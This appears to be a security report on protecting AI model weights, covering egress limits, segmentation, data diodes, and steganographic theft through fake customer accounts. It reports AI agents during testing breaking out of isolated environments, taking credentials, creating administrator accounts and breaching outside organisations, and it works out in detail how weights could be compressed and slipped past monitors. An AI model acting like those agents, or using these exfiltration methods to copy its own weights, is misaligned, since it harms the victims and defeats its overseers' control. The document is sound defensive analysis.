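In under 13 hours, the agents went from running a program in one container to administrator or host-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. Some security controls limited the intrusion. For example, one server's temporary credential did not give access to the secrets stored for the rest of its cluster, and a change that agents proposed to a private code repository never reached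 production. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools and had replaced at least two of the stolen credentials before it knew who the intruder was.

Agents also spread inside OpenAI. On 9 July they replaced a trusted container image in the shared server's store with their own version. Any test machine that fetched the image would have run it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. By 19 July agents had become administrators of a research cluster, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached credentials for several internal systems. After an alert about unusual requests to the identity system, staff stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and started rebuilding the cluster. According to OpenAI, no customer data was affected.

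These agents started inside OpenAI's network and ran with reduced safeguards, which gave them advantages over an outsider. They also crashed a server, which a careful state team would try to avoid because it could attract attention. Human criminals can also move quickly. CrowdStrike, a company that responds to break-ins, measures the time between a criminal breaking into one machine and moving to another. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. Reaching a second machine is much easier than reaching a whole cluster, so these figures mainly show how little time a defender has to contain the first compromised machine.

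After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three in which Claude had broken into the real production systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April 2026 (McKerchar, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*). An entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. According to The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises*, Claude got in through weak passwords and exposed interfaces, and the victims did not notice. They therefore could not have stopped it. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic learned of the failure only by reading the transcripts afterwards.

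In October, agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's systems through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached sales, personnel and IT systems. In Anthropic's account, summarised in AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the company's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff closed the access the same day. The agents saw meeting notes, pay details and internal messages but no source code or weights. This is consistent with a working barrier between the business systems and the weights, but it is weak evidence for one because a real attacker might have stayed for months and looked for a way across.

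### Controls that keep a compromise partial

Most controls that slow lateral movement are ordinary. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends dividing the network and giving people only the access they need, both before development of an AI system begins. The difficulty is that a working company has to make exceptions to these controls.

**Network segmentation** divides a network into zones and allows only approved connections between them. Staff must identify every connection that legitimate work needs, and a wrong rule can stop that work. In an AI cluster, the hosts in a training run exchange data constantly, so a zone can hardly be smaller than the largest job. If one job uses all 10,000 hosts, segmentation can separate them from storage, offices and management systems but does little to separate them from each other. Thiergart and colleagues likewise put their main partition around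 each weight enclave as a whole.

Services shared by several zones are the usual weak point. At OpenAI, the network rules blocked an agent from reaching the internet directly, but the agent got there through the package server, which was allowed to connect. OpenAI has since removed the server from the test environment. It now applies separate network controls at each isolated machine and at the cluster level, and is adding safeguards to prevent a compromised machine from changing its own network rules.

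**Separate credentials for each zone** limit what a thief can do with any one of them. Dunagan and colleagues tested how much removing unnecessary access could help an organisation. Over ten rounds, their program suggested 9,000 changes, and they judged 1,745 practical. The number of machines from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41. More than half of that improvement came in the first round, largely from taking administrator rights away from groups with thousands of members. Most of the later changes required people with powerful accounts to log in only on their own computers.

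Choosing the changes took less than three hours, although making them would have taken much longer. Simple rules worked much less well than analysing the whole network. When Dunagan and colleagues removed rights from large groups and restricted where powerful accounts could log in, more than 240 dangerous starting points remained. Even the full method left 41, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere. Those few computers need much better protection than the rest, and administrators have to accept the inconvenience of using several accounts.

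**Short-lived keys** expire after minutes or hours, so a key stolen today is useless next week. But an intruder who stays on a machine can take each new key as it arrives, which is why the snowball still reached 700 machines in a day even when credentials disappeared almost at once. Jobs across the cluster also come to depend on the system that issues the keys. If that system fails, they may be unable to start, and an attacker who steals its signing key can make valid credentials at will. In one test at OpenAI, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential.

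Rebuilding hosts on a schedule removes intruders nobody has noticed. With 10 unnoticed compromises a year and no rebuilding, an attacker would hold about 50 hosts after five years. If the operator reinstalls every host every 30 days, each foothold lasts 15 days on average, and the attacker holds only about 0.4 hosts at a time. The operator would have to reinstall 333 of the 10,000 hosts a day. If each reinstall takes an hour, only about 14 hosts are out of service at any moment, but long training runs need spare hosts to take over, or they have to pause.

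A monthly schedule is far too slow to stop an intruder who can cross several clusters in 13 hours. It may also deliver fixes too late. The Deep View cites a CrowdStrike finding that attackers exploit 88% of known flaws within two days, though this presumably counts only the flaws that they exploit at all. As OpenAI's experience shows, a fresh copy of flawed software still has the flaw. Reinstallation can also leave malicious firmware in place. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, but that would not protect the firmware in the rest of the machine.

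**Diversity of suppliers** prevents one flaw from compromising everything, but its value depends on how the products are arranged. It helps when data has to pass through both products, as with the paired encryption devices in the SL5 draft. If half of the inference servers come from one maker and half from another, theft can become easier because a flaw in either product exposes the weights, although a saboteur would need flaws in both to bring down the whole service.

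Diversity is also expensive, and some parts have few makers. Thiergart and colleagues ask for several suppliers of critical components only "where feasible". The NIST text they build on warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes.

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use the beta-factor model as one of their simplest methods for estimating how often backup systems fail together. It assumes that a fixed share of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables all the systems at once. Suppose each layer of a defence has a 1% chance of failing. If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.01% with two layers and one in 10^16 with eight. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as one administrator who can switch off every layer, the chance is about 0.11% with two layers and 0.10% with eight. The six extra layers therefore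 add almost no protection until the company restricts that administrator's access.

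## Why the outgoing connection can be easier to secure than every host

Segmentation, separate credentials and regular reinstallation make it harder for an attacker to spread, but none of them guarantees that a compromise stays partial. An egress limit could protect the weights even if every host fell. The argument for relying on one has five premises:

1. A thief who wants to run the model elsewhere has to get the weights out of the protected zone.
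2. Everything that leaves the zone passes through a few boundary devices.
3. These devices do something so simple that engineers can check it completely.
4. They can enforce the limit without recognising an attack.
5. The limit is the same however many hosts the attacker controls.

This argument applies to attackers who want to copy a large file out of the cluster. A limit on outgoing data does not stop an intruder from using the model inside the cluster, and any practical limit would still let a 32-byte key through.

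Rinberg gives the simplest version of the argument in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026). If a machine's only outgoing wire carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, even an attacker with full control of the machine cannot take more than that each day.

A basic limiter keeps an allowance that grows at a steady rate up to a maximum. When a 1,000-byte message arrives, the limiter subtracts 1,000 from the allowance and passes the message on. If the allowance is too small, it delays or discards the message. It does this without reading the message or identifying the sender. Rinberg expects such a limiter to take fewer than 200 lines of code, or to be "literally just the width of a wire". A line that physically runs at 10 megabits per second would take more than 18 days to carry a two-terabyte model, whatever software runs at either end.

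Intrusion detection systems have to distinguish hostile traffic from normal traffic, and a skilled attacker tries to make the two look alike. An egress limit applies to both equally, so disguise does not help the attacker send more. But the limit only delays the theft. Rinberg distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can respond, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow (two years, for example) that newer models have replaced the stolen one by the end. An egress limit can turn a theft of minutes into one of days or weeks. Staff have to find the attacker and stop the theft in that time, and a lower limit gives them longer to do it.

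The number of compromised hosts stops mattering only if the limit applies to their total outgoing traffic. If an operator instead allows each of 800 servers to send one gigabyte a day, an attacker who controls all of them can send 800 gigabytes a day.

### Twenty thousand hosts and four boundary devices

Suppose a cluster has 20,000 hosts, and an attacker has a 0.01% chance per year of compromising each one. Four boundary devices connect the cluster to the outside, and each has ten times a host's risk, or 0.1% per year. If the compromises are independent, the yearly chances are:

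- at least one host falls: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%
- at least one boundary device falls: 1 − (1 − 0.001)^4 ≈ 0.4%

The two chances would be equal only if each boundary device had a yearly risk of about 39%, about 3,900 times that of a host. The company can also afford to protect each boundary device much better, because a $4 million budget would provide $1 million for each of the four devices or $200 for each host.

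The example's assumptions favour the boundary, however. A compromised host does not always give the attacker the weights. If only 1,000 of the hosts can read them, the chance that at least one of those hosts is compromised is 9.5%. The boundary devices may also share an administrator. If an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over that administrator's account, the chance of losing the boundary rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. An attacker who learns that four devices protect the weights will also concentrate on those four, so the risk to each would rise above ten times a host's.

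The example also assumes there are only four ways out. A 5% chance that the operator has overlooked a connection that bypasses the boundary devices would matter more than everything else in the boundary calculation. An operator who has already secured the four devices well should probably spend the next month looking for connections it has missed.

### Other ways out

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, notes that a rate limit works only if it covers every output of every place where the weights are stored. A thief can send different parts of the model through different exits, so the limits add up. If a model has size S and the exits have daily limits C₁ to Cₙ, the theft takes at least

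S / (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) days.

An attacker would need 20 days to copy a two-terabyte model out through one exit limited to 100 gigabytes a day, but only two days through ten such exits. If one exit has no limit, the attacker can use that one, so the limits on the others hardly matter.

| Route | Why it exists | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Management links | Staff and suppliers repair hosts remotely | Send the traffic through the same limiter, or allow repairs only on site |
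| Backups | A copy survives a fire or a failed disk | Keep backups inside a protected zone with its own limit |
| Links to other sites | Jobs and copies of models move between data centres | Limit each link, or carry large files on encrypted drives |
| Removable media and old disks | Technicians bring tools and replace parts | Search people on the way out and destroy disks on site |
| Radio | Phones, wireless chips, hidden transmitters | Ban wireless devices, remove their chips and shield the room |

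Some of these routes come from good security practice. A separate network for the hosts' built-in controllers, for example, may have its own connection to the outside. Encrypting backups helps only if the attacker does not control the machine that encrypts them. A compromised host could encrypt the weights with the attacker's key and send them out as a routine backup for an accomplice at the storage company to collect.

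The routes differ enormously in capacity. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold two terabytes. Researchers have made ordinary computers without wireless hardware leak data through stray radio signals or electrical noise, typically at about a kilobit per second or less. At one kilobit per second, a single host would need about 500 years to send two terabytes. A thousand hosts sending different parts could finish in about six months if their signals did not interfere. A hidden Wi-Fi transmitter running at 100 megabits per second would need less than two days. Looking for extra hardware is therefore more urgent for protecting weights than suppressing every stray signal.

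A company that rents its machines may not control their outgoing connections. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. This seems right for the boundary, since a cloud provider's staff usually run the equipment that connects its data centres to the outside world. A developer that puts the same model on three providers' machines has to trust three sets of boundary devices, and how easily the weights can leave depends on the weakest set.

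Even careful companies can be wrong about where the boundary is, as Anthropic was about the test environments from which Claude broke into outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Cluster operators could similarly try to send a large, harmless file out through every connection they can find.

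### The boundary device as a target

Many companies use commercial firewalls and remote-access gateways at the edge of their networks. Besides counting bytes, these products log staff in, decrypt and inspect traffic, and offer web pages for changing their settings, and attackers regularly find flaws in these functions. In January 2024, CISA ordered US federal agencies to disconnect their Ivanti Connect Secure gateways because attackers were breaking in through them. In September 2025, it issued an emergency order about Cisco firewalls. Attackers had modified the start-up memory on some of these firewalls, which let them keep control through reboots and software updates. Devices like these may carry much more than ten times the risk of an ordinary host.

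A dedicated limiter gives an attacker less to exploit, although 200 lines of code are rarely the whole device. If that code runs on Linux, the limit also depends on an operating system with tens of millions of lines, the network card's firmware and the processor. Engineers can avoid much of this dependence by building the limiter as a simple circuit or using a physically slow line, or they could use a much smaller operating system. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a mathematical proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, matches its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on its tools, and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

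The operator also has to decide who can change the limit. If an administrator can raise it over the network, an attacker who takes over that administrator's computer can raise it too. A safer design has no network connection for settings and requires two people to change them at the device. This makes mistakes slow to fix and can delay legitimate jobs that need more capacity.

Two limiters in a row are much harder to defeat than one. In the example with four exits, suppose each exit has two limiters from different suppliers, and each limiter has a 0.1% yearly risk of being defeated. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance that an attacker defeats both limiters on at least one exit is about one in 250,000. A shared administrator with a 1% yearly risk of being compromised would raise that chance to about 1%.

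A broken limiter should also block traffic rather than let everything through. A single failure can then cut customers off, and a company that adds a spare exit to avoid this must protect another device. Thiergart and colleagues face the same problem with the encryption devices between sites, and list backup arrangements for them among their draft's unresolved questions.

### A building with one entrance

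Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for Redwood Research calls for a building with thick concrete walls, a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and one entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Once training starts, nothing leaves except people, whom guards search and scan on the way out. Technicians work in groups of five and watch one another. Greenblatt expects this to be affordable if the machines need few visits.

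Optical splitters connect the outgoing fibres to several independent meters. These could come from different manufacturing processes, in case someone has tampered with one supplier's chips, and could show the total amount of data sent on a simple offline display. Each meter receives only a copy of the signal, so it can raise an alarm but cannot block the data. On a fast line, the weights could leave before a guard had read the display. Greenblatt therefore also wants outgoing cables that are physically too slow to carry the whole model quickly, even if the meters and all other restrictions fail.

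Training and inference could take place in different buildings. The training building could have even stricter limits because it serves no customers, and staff could carry the finished weights to the inference building under guard.

Greenblatt, who does not claim to be a security expert, guessed that there was about a 25% chance that limits of this kind could fairly cheaply prevent any theft that does not breach the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that restricting and compressing outgoing data would at least be a useful line of defence. The main doubt was how much text a leading model would have to send to its users, rather than whether engineers could build the limiter.

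Most traffic to an inference cluster can go through one-way links. A data diode is a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data physically cannot return. Greenblatt was unsure how easy it would be to make cables one-way, but companies already sell data diodes, and power stations and classified networks use them. Requests, training data and software updates could enter through diodes, while a slower line carried the answers out. In the contract summary example, more than nine-tenths of the bytes would go inwards.

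The drawback is that ordinary internet software relies on confirmation that its data arrived, and a diode cannot carry that confirmation back. The sender therefore has to transmit extra data so that the receiver can repair errors. An inward link can still deliver malicious software or poisoned training data.

### Weight enclaves and the hardware limit

Thiergart and colleagues put one boundary around the whole SL5 network, which may extend to several offices and data centres, and another around each weight enclave inside it. Each enclave also has its own limit on outgoing data. An attacker who gets weights out of an enclave still has to get them out of the wider SL5 network. Staff may not program interactively inside an enclave.

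NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a limit on outgoing data under SC-7(10), its entry on preventing exfiltration. The entry covers many other techniques, including traffic analysis and searching for hidden data. Thiergart and colleagues also use monitoring, but rely mainly on a hardware cap on the data leaving each enclave.

The draft's central assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the company needs other controls. The draft leaves the number of bytes per day to each company, because the right figure depends on the model's size and the attacker. It also suggests ways to send less. Systems that need a lot of data can move into the enclave, and the enclave can remove a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out. A powerful model could also send out only a short plan for an experiment, which weaker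 models in the wider network would carry out.

The draft's requirements for the rooms address several of the routes in the table above. All equipment must use cables, and staff must remove or disable any wireless parts. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from learning about the computations by measuring the power lines. Everyone enters through a small room with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area need hardened, alarmed conduits even when the traffic is encrypted. These rules draw on US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Those standards were not written for buildings full of AI accelerators, and Thiergart and colleagues expect they will need updating.

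### The conflict with training across several sites

Each weight enclave has to fit in one facility. A company may have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network, and it has to use encrypted drives for any transfer above the outgoing limit. Data centres in the wider SL5 network may use network links, protected by paired encryption devices.

This rule conflicts with the way some companies train their largest models. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. In the most common arrangement, each site works on different data, and after every training step the sites combine the changes they have calculated for the model. A full set of changes has one number for each parameter, so it can be as large as the model. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is two terabytes per step. If a step takes 30 seconds, each site has to send about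 67 gigabytes per second. A limit that allowed this would also allow a thief to send a complete copy of the model every 30 seconds.

Combining the changes less often helps, but not nearly enough. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of machines combine their changes only once every 500 steps or so. In this example, that would be about every four hours, and each site would still send the equivalent of almost six copies of the model a day.

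Drives could easily carry the data, since one drive can hold two terabytes, but the delay is a problem. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and exchange their changes once a day by drive. At 30 seconds per step, each site would take 2,880 steps between exchanges, and it is unclear how well a frontier model would learn that way. The drives would also become targets, so the company would have to protect the couriers and the encryption keys.

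A company could also treat two sites as one large enclave, with a fast encrypted link between them and limits only on outside connections. The draft forbids this because Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. They call this an open question and say new evidence may change the requirement. Even with perfect encryption, an intruder at one site could move the whole model to the other, so the exits at both sites would have to be equally secure. For now, a company that wants this level of protection probably has to choose between one very large site and much slower communication between sites.

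### Which companies use egress limits

Anthropic has been the most open about using egress limits. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of stricter safeguards for more capable models. These included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". At the time, the controls still relied partly on security systems that could block traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use.

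In its full report on the protections, Anthropic described the limit as more unusual and experimental than its other new controls, most of which followed established practice. To set it up, the company had to work out the routes by which data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting intruders. Learning these routes may be the most dependable benefit of a first egress limit, since an operator has to find them before limiting them. Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought the weights might eventually need.

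Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists egress limits first among ten notable controls. Anthropic claims only that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It applies the same reasoning to its own models, saying that employees who watch for jobs with unusual outgoing traffic might notice if Claude Opus 4.6 tried to copy its weights out. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February report gives the size of the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

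The egress limits were still among Anthropic's ten listed controls in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the egress limits have known weaknesses. The protections as a whole still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of attacks, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet withstand them.

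Anthropic has since said that, as part of a security effort that began in April 2026, it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Because this rule restricts where data can go, fewer connections need a bandwidth limit to control how much leaves. In an October update to its roadmap, the company reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and had studied which systems would take longest to adapt to a network without outside connections.

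OpenAI's public descriptions are less specific about how much data can leave. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists isolated environments with "restricted egress" among the measures in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*. That phrase often means a list of permitted destinations, which would not stop a thief from sending a large file to one of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, CPO Magazine reported in August that OpenAI was adding controls to further isolate the networks in its research environments.

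The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's, for dangerous capabilities. Different combinations of controls can meet the same level, so these recommendations don't show whether the company limits outgoing data. Contributors to the SL5 draft include Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's former head of security; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

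## Setting the size of an egress limit

Anthropic has not published the size of its limit, but anyone can calculate what a limit of a given size would achieve. Suppose a model has size M and the attacker can compress it to a fraction c of that size. The limit lets L bytes out per day, and the attacker can use a share u of them. The theft then takes

T = (M × c) / (L × u) days.

The earlier example, in which a two-terabyte model took 20 days to steal at 100 gigabytes a day, assumed that the attacker used the full allowance and didn't compress the model. Compressing the model to a tenth of its size cuts the time to two days. If the attacker compresses the model but can use only 1% of the allowance, the theft takes 200 days.

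The defender directly controls only L. The compression depends on the attacker's skill, and the usable share depends on how closely the defender inspects the traffic and how many hosts the attacker controls.

### Stealing a model through fake customers

Brown and colleagues apply this calculation to their attacker with fake accounts, who relies on steganography, which means hiding data (here the weights) inside output that looks normal. In their version, L × u becomes E × N × s, where E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data:

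T = Mc / (ENs).

They also assume that the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, and that the attack ends once the defender notices it. An attack that needs T days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which makes 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The attacker has 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million users, because a larger share would probably attract attention. Earlier research had hidden up to five bits in each word of text, about a tenth of the bits needed to write the word, so s is 0.1. The chance of detection is 0.1% per day. Without compression, the theft takes

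2.88 × 10^13 / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days,

and the chance of success is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25%. If the attacker compresses the model 32-fold, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time.

An egress limit large enough for pictures and sound makes the theft much easier. One compressed image of 1.5 megabytes contains 50 times as much data as the ten pages of text. The table applies the formula to the four kinds of use that Brown and colleagues consider, with each row adding to the one above.

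| Each user receives per day | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| One image as well | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| 30 minutes of speech as well | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | 99.98% |
| 30 minutes of video as well | 3.7 hours | 99.98% | 7 minutes | Over 99.99% |

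A company can avoid the lower rows by generating images, speech and video on separate servers that do not hold the language model's weights. Brown and colleagues suggest limiting the data that passes between the two groups of servers. Only text then has to leave the language model's servers, so the first row applies to them whatever customers receive.

The success rates depend heavily on the 0.1% daily chance of detection, which is little more than a guess. At 1%, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues also keep the chance constant however fast the attacker works, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The times in the table are therefore more informative than the success rates.

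Most of the 6,000 days come from inspecting the traffic rather than from the limit. The 100 million users receive a total of three terabytes of text a day. If the limit were set at exactly that amount and nobody inspected the traffic, an attacker who could use the whole limit could steal the uncompressed model in 1.2 days and the compressed one in 54 minutes. Inspection makes the theft take 5,000 times as long in the example because the attacker has to make the stolen data look like ordinary answers to ordinary customers.

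### One cap or many quotas

How much the number of compromised hosts affects the usable share u depends on where the operator applies the limit. In the example of the cluster with 800 inference servers and a two-terabyte model, the operator caps the whole facility at one terabyte a day, and ordinary answers use 600 gigabytes of it.

The limiter counts bytes regardless of which host sent them, so a single compromised host with a fast connection can use all 400 gigabytes of spare capacity. It would finish the theft in five days without delaying any customer's answer. Controlling more hosts would hardly speed up the theft unless the attacker was willing to interrupt the service.

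The operator could instead divide the terabyte into a quota of 1.25 gigabytes a day for each host. The attacker's share is then the fraction of hosts they control. The table assumes that compromised hosts send only weights.

| Compromised hosts | One cap for the facility | A quota for each host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 1,600 days |
| 40 | 4.7 days | 40 days |
| 800 | 2 days | 2 days |

Quotas help a great deal when the attacker controls few hosts, but they don't help when the attacker controls all of them. Relying on quotas therefore means assuming that the compromise is small. The two days in the last row do not depend on that assumption.

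In a comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, one reader objected that a company would notice if every request failed for 24 hours, so the attacker's real allowance depends on the spare capacity and on how long an obvious attack can continue. Rinberg agreed and suggested scaling the result, so that an attacker with a tenth of the data centre would need ten times as long. This scaling is correct for quotas but can be badly wrong under a single cap, because one host may be able to use all the spare capacity.

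Quotas have two practical drawbacks. The operator has to enforce them outside the hosts, for example in the network switches, which means trusting many more devices. Demand is also uneven, so a quota has to exceed a host's average traffic. If the operator doubles every quota to allow for busy hosts, the 40-host theft takes 20 days instead of 40. Using both kinds of limit makes sense because the facility's cap stays in place if the attacker gets control of the switches.

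Operators can also put limits around groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers slow links between small groups as a way to stop a state from secretly combining them for training, and compares this with upload limits for an entire data centre. Preventing training and preventing theft require different limits. If each exchange of training data took ten hours, training across the groups might become impractical, but a thief could easily wait that long.

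### Allowing for busy hours

Traffic varies over the day, so a limit set at the daily average would delay answers every afternoon. The usual solution is a token bucket, the limiter with a growing allowance described earlier. (The "tokens" here are permissions to send data, not pieces of words.) If the allowance grows at rate r up to a maximum of B, at most B + rt can leave in any period of length t.

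The bucket's maximum size matters because an attacker can wait until the bucket is full and then empty it at full line speed. If ordinary traffic averages one terabyte a day, a 14-gigabyte bucket can cover ten minutes at three times the average rate, and an attacker would gain little from it.

The daily cycle is harder to accommodate. If traffic varies smoothly between 0.5 and 1.5 times its average over the day, the bucket has to hold about 160 gigabytes to carry the night's unused allowance into the afternoon. An attacker who had compressed a trillion-parameter model to 144 gigabytes, which may be possible, could send all of it from a full bucket in about 12 seconds over a line of 100 gigabits per second.

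The operator could keep the bucket small and set the rate for the busiest hour, at 1.5 terabytes a day. The attacker could then use the quiet hours to take 144 gigabytes in less than four hours of one night. Rinberg suggests allowing short bursts under a hard cap over a longer period, such as a day. With a daily cap of 1.1 terabytes in this example, the attacker could still take the 144 gigabytes at night, and the company would find out only when customers' answers hit the cap in the evening. A limit that follows expected traffic hour by hour would leave the attacker less room, but would delay more answers on unusual days.

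### How small a stolen model can get

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, typically to a half or a quarter of their original size. A thief can accept much heavier compression because the stolen copy does not have to work immediately. Brown and colleagues tested how much a thief could compress a model.

The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list of typical groups, so only the entry's number has to be stored. It then compresses the remaining error the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds an approximate model and repairs it with further training.

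They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used one billion tokens for the repair, compared with seven trillion in the model's original training. The last column shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The middle column is for a trillion-parameter model compressed in the same way.

| Bits per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Qwen2-1.5B's score on MMLU |
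|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 2 TB | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 254 GB | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 48.4% |

At 1.15 bits, the model lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. A model with random weights and the same repair training scored 25.6%, so the knowledge came from the stolen weights, not the repair training. AQLM, a leading method designed for running models efficiently, fell to 23.5% at the same size.

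The exam score doesn't capture all the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original did. The larger Qwen2-7B did much worse on the exam, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. Its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's, so the shorter repair may explain the result more than the model's size does. A thief with a state's resources could do far more repair training than either experiment did.

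The most alarming figure is a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would fit into 12.5 gigabytes. But Brown and colleagues measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not run full evaluations of the resulting model. Small errors in individual weights can add up over many layers, so a close match does not guarantee a useful model. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, which is a reason to plan for better compression than the Qwen2 results showed, but it is still a hypothesis that a model compressed 160-fold would be useful.

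The 32-fold compression in the 188-day example is also optimistic for the attacker. It corresponds to 0.5 bits per parameter, and Qwen2-1.5B had already lost about a quarter of its advantage over random weights at 0.58 bits.

For planning, counting bits per parameter is safer than dividing the file size by 16. Many companies already run models at eight or four bits per parameter, and a thief who starts from such a file can't shrink it by as much. About one bit per parameter seems a reasonable assumption for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites earlier work in which two of the same researchers judged this level likely to be feasible. At that level, a trillion-parameter model would be a file of roughly 125 to 150 gigabytes.

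The attacker also has to compress the model inside the cluster, which takes processor time and memory that the defender might notice. Brown and colleagues leave this overhead out of their formula, but point out that an attacker could compress and send the model piece by piece. Redwood Research's Greenblatt considers an attacker who instead uses the cluster to train a smaller imitation of the model and steals that. This would occupy many accelerators for a long time, so it would be hard to hide.

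### Protecting the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights to hinder a thief. The first makes them harder to compress. Compression works partly because rows of a layer's weights resemble each other, so they trained a small model with a penalty on this resemblance. After 100 million tokens of training, the weights needed only 3–10% more bits for the same accuracy. In the text-only example, this would extend the theft from 188 days to between 193 and 206.

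The second defence changes the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. Part of a language model multiplies two tables of weights together, and only their product affects the answer. The defender can therefore multiply one table by a matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse without changing what the model does. But an attacker who has both tables from the same interval can calculate the product, which never changes, and derive a standard form of the tables from it. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer this way, and it worked inside a smaller model after a few dozen training steps.

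An attacker with enough disk space may be able to get around the defence more easily by saving one compressed copy of the model on a compromised host and sending it out over several months. Later changes to the live model would not affect this copy, so the defender would have to find the file or reinstall the host before the attacker finished.

The third defence is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. The test version stored 128 bits in a single layer and took a tenth of a second to compute. The researchers could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether someone could remove it deliberately, and heavy compression might also damage it. Brown and colleagues consider watermarking the most attractive of the three defences because it takes little compute and works reasonably well. But it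 doesn't slow the theft, and the owner can read the mark only by getting hold of the stolen weights, which is easy if a criminal publishes them but not if an intelligence agency keeps them secret.

### Making the answers smaller

The limit has to let customers' answers through, so a company can lower it by shrinking the answers. Greenblatt proposes doing this with a second, weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. One copy of the weak model runs beside the strong one inside the protected zone, and an identical copy runs outside.

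The method is called arithmetic coding. The strong model writes an answer, and the weak model predicts each token from the ones before it. A token to which the weak model gives probability q takes about −log₂(q) bits to send, so a token at 90% takes 0.15 bits, one at 50% takes one bit, and one at 0.1% takes about ten. The copy of the weak model outside makes the same predictions and uses the bits it receives to reconstruct the answer exactly. The questions don't have to be sent back out, because they are already available there.

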